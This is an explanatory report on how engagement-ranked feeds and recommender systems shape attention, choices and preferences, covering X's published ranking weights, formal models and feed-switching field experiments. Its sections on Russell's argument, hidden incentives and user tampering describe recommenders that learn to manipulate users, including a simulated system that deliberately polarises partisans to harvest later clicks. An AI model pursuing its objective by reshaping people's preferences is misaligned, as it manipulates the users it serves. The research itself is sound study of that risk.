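# How attention-economy design and recommender systems shape user preferences and choices

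## How platforms compete for attention and rank what people see

An attention economy is a market in which firms compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell it to advertisers. Most social networks and video sites charge their users little or nothing and earn more the longer people stay. To keep people there, they use recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Critics say this distorts what people attend to, what they choose and what they value, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

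The idea that attention is scarce predates the web. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The essay appeared in a volume on computers and the public interest, according to Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon reasoned that information uses up its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien quote the same sentence at the start of a chapter on how firms work, including its less famous second half about the need to allocate attention efficiently among too many sources.

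Simon thought that designers of information systems mistakenly built them to deliver more information when people needed them to filter it. A recommender system is such a filter, and some filter is unavoidable on a site with millions of new posts a day. Even a chronological feed, which many studies use as the comparison, filters posts by showing only those from accounts the user follows, newest first. So the dispute is mostly about what goal the filter should serve and who sets it.

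### How time becomes revenue

A platform funded by advertising earns roughly time spent × ads shown per hour × price per ad. In a hypothetical example, a user spends 30 minutes a day on an app and sees an ad every two minutes, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, so the user brings in 7.5 cents a day. If a design change raises daily use to 33 minutes, the user brings in 8.25 cents at almost no extra cost to the platform. Across a hundred million users, the difference is $750,000 a day. More time on the app also produces more data on what each person responds to, which helps advertisers target their ads and so raises the price.

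A platform doesn't necessarily gain from every extra minute of use. People who regret the time they spend on an app may delete it, so a firm that cares about next year's revenue has some reason to avoid causing that regret. How much this restrains platforms in practice is an open question, and much of the later evidence is relevant to it.

Engagement is measured behaviour on a platform, such as time spent, clicks, replies and shares. Engagement-based ranking orders items by their predicted engagement.

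### How a feed comes together

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published much of its code. When it first did so in 2023, no major social media platform had ever released its engagement formula, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 per request in the 2025 code, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). It takes some from accounts the user follows and uses models of what the user has liked and interacted with to find others from accounts they don't follow. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts that are too old.

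A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk through the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The next step boils them down to one number:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

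Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. The score is the sum of weight times predicted probability over all the actions.

Suppose a platform ranks posts using only two actions, likes and replies. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from a given viewer and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If a reply has ten times the weight of a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so B ranks first, even though the viewer and the posts are the same.

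Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probability of each reaction, a forecasting task that a model can do well or badly, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. They also point out that adding up the weighted probabilities lets any reaction substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that is unlikely to get replies can still rank high on predicted likes alone.

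The ranking system adjusts each post's summed score before setting the final order. In the August 2026 code, JOPR found that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account can't fill the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75%. A further step spreads out similar posts. Of the few thousand candidates, the system selects 50 and shows the user about 35, with advertisements in between.

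The user's response then affects later rankings. It soon becomes part of the user's recent history, which helps determine the next batch of candidates. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on records of what people did with the posts they saw. Those records cover only the posts the system showed, in the positions where it showed them. The data on what users like is therefore partly a product of earlier rankings, so it is hard to tell from platform logs alone whether a recommender has learned a taste or helped create it.

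### What X's published weights show

Until recently, outsiders could see X's ranking formula but not its current weights. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 30 ranking weights, all set to a placeholder of zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. On 13 August 2026, X published a file of working weights. Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the fullest list.

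| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

So a reply had ten times the weight of a like, as in the example above. In the 2023 code, a reply's weight was 27 times that of a like (13.5 versus 0.5).

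People quickly misread the list, dividing the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. According to the note, as relayed by Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. Under the August weights, posts A and B score 0.10 and 0.27. If the model put the chance that this viewer would report post B at 0.1%, which is unusually high, B would lose 0.234 and drop below A.

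The time a viewer is expected to spend on a post also counts directly toward its ranking. JOPR lists a weight of 0.004 for each second that the viewer is likely to spend looking at it. JOPR doesn't specify whether the code feeds raw seconds into the sum, but if it does, ten extra seconds would add 0.04, as much as an eight-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like.

X's ranking weights keep changing. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, an AI-assisted reading of a release from about the start of December 2026, X user Mick put the weight for a like at 0.708 and for "not interested" at −55.72, after several smaller changes since August. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, a labelled post gets no credit for the replies it is likely to draw. One switch is missing from the public code, so it's unclear whether this is in use.

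The weights probably matter less than the two-post example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and then swapped in the 2026 weights for replies and quotes. The two orderings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The example sets likes against replies, but a post that draws many of one often draws many of the other. However, the simulation covered only one corpus and a handful of actions, and a small average change could still matter for particular kinds of post.

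The published code is also limited as evidence, because outsiders can't confirm that X runs it and some values differ between experimental groups of users. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 points at which the 2025 code depends on something X withheld, including the instructions that Grok, X's own language model, uses to label posts as "spam" or "low quality". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* raised the same doubt about Grok's role after an earlier release. X has also ranked posts by factors other than engagement. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer runs this explicit boost, although subscriber status is still an input to the ranking model. None of these figures applies to TikTok, YouTube or Instagram.

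### Design features that hold people

Ranking determines which posts appear, while the design around them affects how easily a person stops using the platform. A few design features come up often in research and in legal cases over addictive design.

Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, so the page has no end where they might pause. Autoplay makes continued watching the default by starting the next video unless the viewer intervenes. Notifications reach people who have already left, and they often depend on a recommender too. Bekavac and Mayer found, for example, that the push-notification service in X's 2025 code still calls a component that by default puts paying subscribers' posts first. Public like counts give people who have posted a reason to come back and check.

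Someone who pulls down to refresh a feed can't tell in advance whether they'll get something delightful or nothing much. Critics compare this unpredictable reward to a slot machine, and to experiments in which animals that got food after an unpredictable number of lever presses kept pressing long after the food stopped. The comparison is suggestive, but email and chronological feeds are unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that a designer set out to exploit it.

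These features can all operate at once, which makes experiments harder to interpret. A study that changes the ranking but leaves autoplay and notifications in place tests only the ranking. If usage barely changes, the other features may still have a large effect on it.

### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Someone who watches videos of street fights for an hour and then says they'd like to see fewer of them has a revealed preference for the videos and a stated preference against them.

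Engagement-based ranking relies mainly on revealed preference. There is a decent case for this, since behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, and people in surveys tend to give respectable answers or misjudge their own habits. But behaviour is ambiguous. Li and Gao class replies as "thoughtful" engagement because they take effort to write, yet the formula credits a reply even if it is an insult. People also do things they would rather not do, which some formal models represent by dividing the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one.

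Platforms collect some stated preferences through tools such as the "not interested" button, and JOPR found a slot for an occasional survey at position 12 of X's feed. Outside researchers can also compare what users say they value with what their feeds show them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that did this for 715 American X users, using a browser extension to record their feeds. When a feed departs from what people say they want, the comparison doesn't show which is the better guide to their interests.

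### Attention, choices and preferences

Suppose someone opens an app planning to spend five minutes and stays an hour, mostly watching boxing clips. Critics who blame the app could mean that its design captured the person's attention, that it steered them to boxing when they would have been as happy with cookery, or that it gave them a taste for boxing they didn't have before. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

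The best evidence that design captures attention is an experiment that removes a feature for a random group of users and measures whether they spend less time on the platform. A drop would show that the feature affects time spent, but not that it harms users, since better videos also keep people longer. The more serious charge is that people have a self-control problem, meaning they use a platform more than their own considered plan calls for. Testing this requires evidence of the plan, such as how long people said beforehand that they wanted to spend, or whether they adopt a tool that limits their use.

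Steering people's choices is easier to demonstrate than a change in their tastes. Researchers can show randomly chosen groups the same items in different orders and compare what they pick. The groups' choices can differ even if their tastes stay the same, because people mostly choose from what is in front of them. Li and Gao review an earlier randomised field experiment in which the design of a recommender changed how diverse sales were. That result is evidence of steering, but it does not by itself establish whether any shopper's tastes changed.

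A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what a system showed them. Evidence for one has to come from after the exposure, and preferably from somewhere the recommender doesn't control. For example, someone who was shown boxing videos might look for boxing on a different site a month later. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports roughly this kind of result. In research on nearly 5,000 X users, switching on the algorithmic feed changed political opinions, and the effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. This rules out an effect that lasts only while the algorithmic feed is on, but people may have followed new accounts in the meantime, which would have changed their chronological feed too. They may also have learned about something that already suited their tastes, since a person who discovers boxing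 through a recommendation and keeps watching might have enjoyed it earlier if they had known about it.

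## Formal models of engagement optimisation and preference change

Theorists have two worries about engagement-based ranking. The first is that a platform may misread people who have fixed tastes but struggle with self-control, and so give them more of something they would rather have less of. The second is that a platform may change what people want, perhaps because people with certain tastes are easier to keep clicking. A platform could have either problem without the other.

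### A platform that misreads its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains what can go wrong when a platform infers what people want from how long they stay. It gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

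In their model, a user sees one item after another and has two parts: an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
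- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.

A session starts with a stretch in which system 2 is getting something out of it. Since system 2 has had enough with probability 1−q after each item, this stretch lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each is worth v−W on balance. After that, system 2 would like to leave but can only do so when an item fails to hook system 1. The last item that system 2 wanted may itself fail to hook system 1, in which case the user leaves at once. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p/(1−p), and each costs the user W. Adding the two stretches gives

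$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It can anticipate how a session will probably go, and does not open the app if the expected net benefit is negative.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the worthwhile stretch lasts ten items on average and brings a benefit of 10.

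| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per session | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (21.5 if the user came) | 0 (−1.5 if the user came) |

Suppose engineers gradually make a feed more moreish, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9. They see the average session grow from 11 items to 19 and conclude that people like the changes, but the benefit to the user falls from 9 to 1. A further small increase, past p = 10/11 (about 0.909), makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and they prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no net benefit.

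The problem arises even though the model assumes that the platform cares only about the user's welfare, because the platform observes session length and not benefit. A different team might keep p at 0.5 and raise q from 0.9 to about 0.944 by finding videos that hold people's considered interest for longer. Its sessions would also average 19 items, but the benefit to the user would be 17. Average session length can't distinguish this feed from the one with a benefit of 1. Changing the business model therefore wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. A subscription service that judged its recommendations by hours watched could make the same mistake, and so could a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked people's feeds using their past behaviour.

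### When engagement is a good guide

Moreish content can be good for users, because people often enjoy the things that hook them. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a case in which value rises along with moreishness. If v = 2 + p in the example above, the user's benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at about p = 0.95. A platform that starts with a dull feed and increases engagement therefore benefits its users until p reaches about 0.68, after which further increases make them worse off. Session length rises throughout, so the platform can't use it to detect the turning point.

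They also prove a more general result. If the content that maximises engagement isn't the best content for the user, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per item. The second case can occur even if the user has no impulsive self, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

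A platform could try to find out which situation it is in:

- It could survey people after sessions of different lengths. In the worked example with p = 0.9, a long session is on average worth no more to the user than a short one, which should show up in the answers. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so their best use may be to check whether engagement is trustworthy for a given kind of content.
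- It could insert suggested breaks. If many people leave when they reach one, they were probably there on impulse. Autoplay does the reverse, since it gives system 2 fewer chances to step in.
- It could count how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. Someone with better things to do (W = 1.5) would quit at p = 0.77, well before the user in the example. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign.

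In the model, the risk of losing regretful users only partly restrains a platform. If all users were identical, the platform could learn the point at which they quit and stop just short of it, at about 20 items per session. Users would keep coming back even though they gained almost nothing. The threat of leaving protects users better when they differ, because each increase in moreishness then drives some of them away.

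Users might also try to correct the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this with the example of someone who opens a music service at work, wanting calm music. After the first track, autoplay takes over, and the person's impulsive side lets other kinds of music run for longer. If they use the service regardless, the algorithm has no incentive to recommend calm music. To steer it, they have to engage less often and so give up some sessions they might have liked.

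Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p or q for any real platform, so we can't tell from their model how much of this happens in practice. They also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which someone who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos might dispute. They assume that users don't change over time, but acknowledge that habit formation may play a major role in overuse.

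### Russell's argument that clicks reward changing the user

The best-known version of the worry about changing users comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who set it out in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a shorter statement of the same ideas, the claim is that content-selection algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". The argument has roughly these steps:

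1. A platform trains its recommender to maximise clicks, or something similar, over a long period.
2. The recommender can get more clicks from people whose clicks are easier to predict.
3. What people see affects what they like, and some of these changes make them more predictable. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are an example.
4. The training process can detect this effect, so it gives credit to a recommendation made today for clicks that come much later.
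5. Training will therefore favour recommendations that make people more predictable, even at the cost of some clicks now.

No one at the company has to intend this or even know about it.

Step 2 needs to be more precise, since a person who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to an advertiser. The argument requires that some tastes be easier to satisfy than others. This seems plausible, because there may be more content for one taste than another, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. Step 3 is a claim about human psychology, so computer science cannot establish it. Most of the technical work concerns step 4.

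### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* why training the recommender only on immediate clicks might not block step 4.

Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. For a recommender, this could be a change in what existing users want or in who the users are. If a site's inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the remaining audience may be easier to predict even though nobody has changed their mind. The recommender would then appear to perform better, just as it would if users' preferences had shifted.

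Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the algorithm's score, but hidden if training doesn't lead to that behaviour. Training on immediate clicks hides the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, so a change in the training procedure could lead the algorithm to act on it.

They demonstrated this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gains the program half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next, so it should cooperate if it looks ahead and defect if it counts only the current round. When the researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, ordinary training produced defection, as intended.

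They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The programs now often cooperated. Each still learned only from its current round, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores at the time of selection, so they were copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common. Even without selection, giving future rewards zero weight does not guarantee that a program will ignore them. When the researchers tried Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with this setting, it still ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs, because the program's current choice was correlated with its previous one.

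Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where putting an article at the top of the page always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. This guarantees a feedback loop, so the experiment tests only whether selection makes it stronger. Population-based training with 20 recommenders did strengthen the loop, as accuracy improved sooner and readers' interests shifted faster and further than under ordinary training. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, readers' interests shifted less than under ordinary training.

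As a remedy, the researchers proposed rotating the learners between environments so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Some recommenders are designed to account for future rewards. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse these systems with a causal diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to the user's later clicks, and then to the system's reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its reward along that path.

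They also propose a counterfactual test for whether a trained system actually "exploits" tampering. The test compares the real system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system exploits tampering.

In their simulation, a program recommends 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. After seeing an article from the opposing side, a partisan user becomes more likely to click on their own side's articles. This rule is loosely based on studies of how people react to opposing views on social media.

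After training on five simulated users, the program treated left-wing users in three stages. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles. Users seldom clicked on these articles, but seeing them pushed users further left. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which drew clicks. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't shift. The same stages appeared with partisan users who weren't in its training.

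In the middle stage, the recommender gives up clicks now to gain more later. Suppose this stage lasts eight articles, each with a 10% chance of a click, when a left-wing article would have had a 40% chance. The recommender loses 2.4 expected clicks. To recover them over the last 15 articles, the chance of a click has to rise from 40% to at least 56%. Tampering therefore increases total clicks only if the user's tastes shift a lot, or if the session is long enough for a small shift to make up the loss.

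Manipulation seems to have brought only a modest benefit, even in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the program with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. The alternative earned similar rewards, though its random phase would have polarised some users a little by accident. They see this as a reason for more concern, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a far less manipulative one would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that a company that knew to check for tampering could avoid it without losing much.

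### Estimating shifts and penalising the unsafe ones

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to look for shifts in users' preferences caused by a recommender before releasing it. A company starts with logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. It uses the logs to train a model that estimates each person's current preferences and predicts their next choice from them. It can then run the new recommender on simulated users and track how their estimated preferences change. Because the logs record choices, not preferences, the method has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

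The company also needs some way to tell which shifts are a problem. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They list a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and treat large departures from these as grounds for a closer look. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the user had a recommender that picked items at random, which they call a natural preference shift and use as a stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

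$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at time t, $u_t$ describes their preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ describes the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Each product is the item's value according to one set of preferences. If someone has come to love boxing clips and now watches little else, the clips have a high value by their current preferences and a low value by their old ones, so D is large.

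Finally, the company can put these measures into training, by rewarding the recommender for choices that also have value according to the safe preferences. In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to all three valuations:

| Training | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
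| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that sells advertising probably wouldn't. Because the setting is so artificial, the percentage is a poor guide to how much engagement a real platform would lose. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender only on simulated users modelled from logs, without access to the "true" preferences.

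The choice of baseline is harder to defend. A random feed is also an influence, and few people develop their tastes by looking at random items. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences relative to a baseline, and accepts that the appropriate baseline varies with culture and with a person's stage of development. Such a limit also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. It would flag a new love of opera as readily as a new gambling habit, so it can't determine which preference changes are wrong.

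### Whether the argument applies to real platforms

The simulations all assume step 3 of Russell's argument. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with exposure, and Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans react against the other side. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly when they had certain tastes, and say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentives. The results are informative about what training does if people are malleable in these ways, but they are not evidence that people are malleable in these ways.

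Real users may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these people's opinions, though they also consume less content.

Much of what worries Russell has a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content today, so a recommender that maximises immediate clicks would show it to them, and some of them might become more extreme as a by-product. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff (2021), asked an online forum for evidence of Russell's claim. One commenter suggested asking whether training would still select extreme content if it didn't make people more predictable, and guessed that it would.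 That question is essentially the counterfactual test that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose.

The by-product explanation requires only a feedback loop. Suppose someone likes boxing and cookery equally and happens to click on boxing first. The recommender then shows more boxing, and if seeing more of it increases their interest, they come to prefer boxing, even though nothing in the training rewards that change. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less. Shortening the horizon would therefore weaken the incentive to change people without stopping the changes.

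Feedback loops can also hide tastes that a person already has. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows them that category, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake. In a field experiment, a temporary intervention interrupted this loop and had lasting effects on the feed.

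A good objection to Russell's account of the typical feed is that such feeds optimise over short horizons. X's published formula, for example, does not include next month's clicks. But the objection is getting weaker as companies look for ways to optimise for the long term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one that Pinterest tested in its production system. Data on whether people keep coming back are sparse and slow to arrive, so the engineers used a proxy for long-term use. They rewarded the recommender for what users did soon after a recommendation, such as following a "rabbit hole" of related pins. In long-running A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, this significantly increased engagement and retention.

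Optimising for retention should discourage content that people regret enough to leave the platform, but it also gives the system the longer horizon that Russell's argument requires. The Pinterest result doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, since people may have come back because the recommendations suited them better.

Even when the model has a short horizon, the company that runs it usually has a longer one. Engineers test several versions of a recommender for a few weeks, keep the one that people use most, and retrain it on data from people whom earlier versions have already influenced. If one version happens to nudge people towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, it will tend to do better by the end of the test, and the engineers will keep it without knowing why. Krueger and colleagues studied the same selection process, but with population-based training making the selection instead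 of employees. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) notes that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in platform usage, which creates pressure to select on usage.

This reply shows that a short training horizon doesn't rule out selection for preference shifts, but it gives little reason to expect large ones. Population-based training can select repeatedly among many copies, whereas a company compares fewer versions using noisy measurements. A shift also affects the outcome only if it improves the measured results before the test ends. However, A/B tests generally keep each user in the same group throughout, so the effects of a version that changes its users do show up in that version's results. Rotating users between versions would be equivalent to the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tried, which failed in their news simulation.

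Freitas-Groff doubted that the effect was large. Changing someone's tastes probably takes prolonged exposure to many recommendations, and the clicks on those recommendations should influence the algorithm far more than any later gain from the changed tastes. Freitas-Groff also pointed out that merely discovering a new YouTube channel can make someone's clicks more predictable.

The replies offered little direct evidence. One cited Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, which show that a large platform had tried the relevant technique, but not that it changed anyone's preferences. Others mentioned anecdotes about people transformed by partisan news. An analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon users, republished by HackerNoon, did find that a measure of how hard it is to change one's preferences on the site had grown over time, but the researchers were reluctant to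 generalise to all Amazon customers because their way of calculating the measure biased the sample.

Freitas-Groff suggested a more informative experiment, in which one group of people uses a recommender and another doesn't, and both are then put in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. As a commenter replied, even a positive result wouldn't show whether training had favoured the change because it improved the recommender's performance on its objective or had produced it as a side effect.

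## Field experiments that change the feed: effects on opinions and perceptions

The formal models assume that people change in response to what they see. Field experiments can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. The largest experiments are about politics, so they measure opinions and feelings about other people more than tastes. An opinion isn't quite a preference, since a user could come to think that a prosecution is unfair without wanting anything new.

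### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to test whether ranked feeds drive political camps apart by mostly showing people views they already hold. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of both platforms from the default ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

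Other teams in the project tested different changes to Facebook's feed. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and another experiment cut down on reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on the project's papers, took the results to show that adjusting feeds is a limited way to depolarise people.

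These results count against the idea that ranked feeds have large political effects that fade soon after someone leaves them. They are weaker evidence that ranked feeds have no political effects. Critics have objected that Meta altered its ranking during the study. The comparison group kept the default feed, so if the change made that feed milder than usual, the experiment would have understated the effect of the ordinary feed. The participants had also used ranked feeds before the study, so the experiment could measure the effect of removing the algorithm but not any lasting effect it had already had on them.

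### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed both on and off. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

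Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, which gave the researchers two experiments. The first compared people who stayed on the chronological feed with people who switched the algorithm on, among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed. The second compared people who stayed on the algorithmic feed with people who switched it off, among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

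Switching the algorithm on made a difference:

| Started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |

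Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into a single index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare results from surveys with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would then move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.03, the size of another result below, would move them to about the 51st. The same average shift could mean that everyone changed their views slightly or that a few people changed theirs a lot. In this case, the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents,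 with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this comparison included three times as many people. Neither change had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from 21% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while liberal posts barely changed, at 32% and 33%. The change in political slant was therefore modest, and even the algorithmic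 feeds had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

It's unclear why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the political shift could be a by-product of ranking by engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. If so, the same software could push opinion leftwards in another country or year. The experiment compared the feeds as X had built them, so its results can't show whether this happened or X deliberately favoured conservative posts.

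### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off by looking at whom people follow. Suppose someone has only ever used the chronological feed and mostly follows newspapers. They switch to the algorithmic feed, see a post by a conservative activist they had never heard of, like it, and follow the activist. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts.

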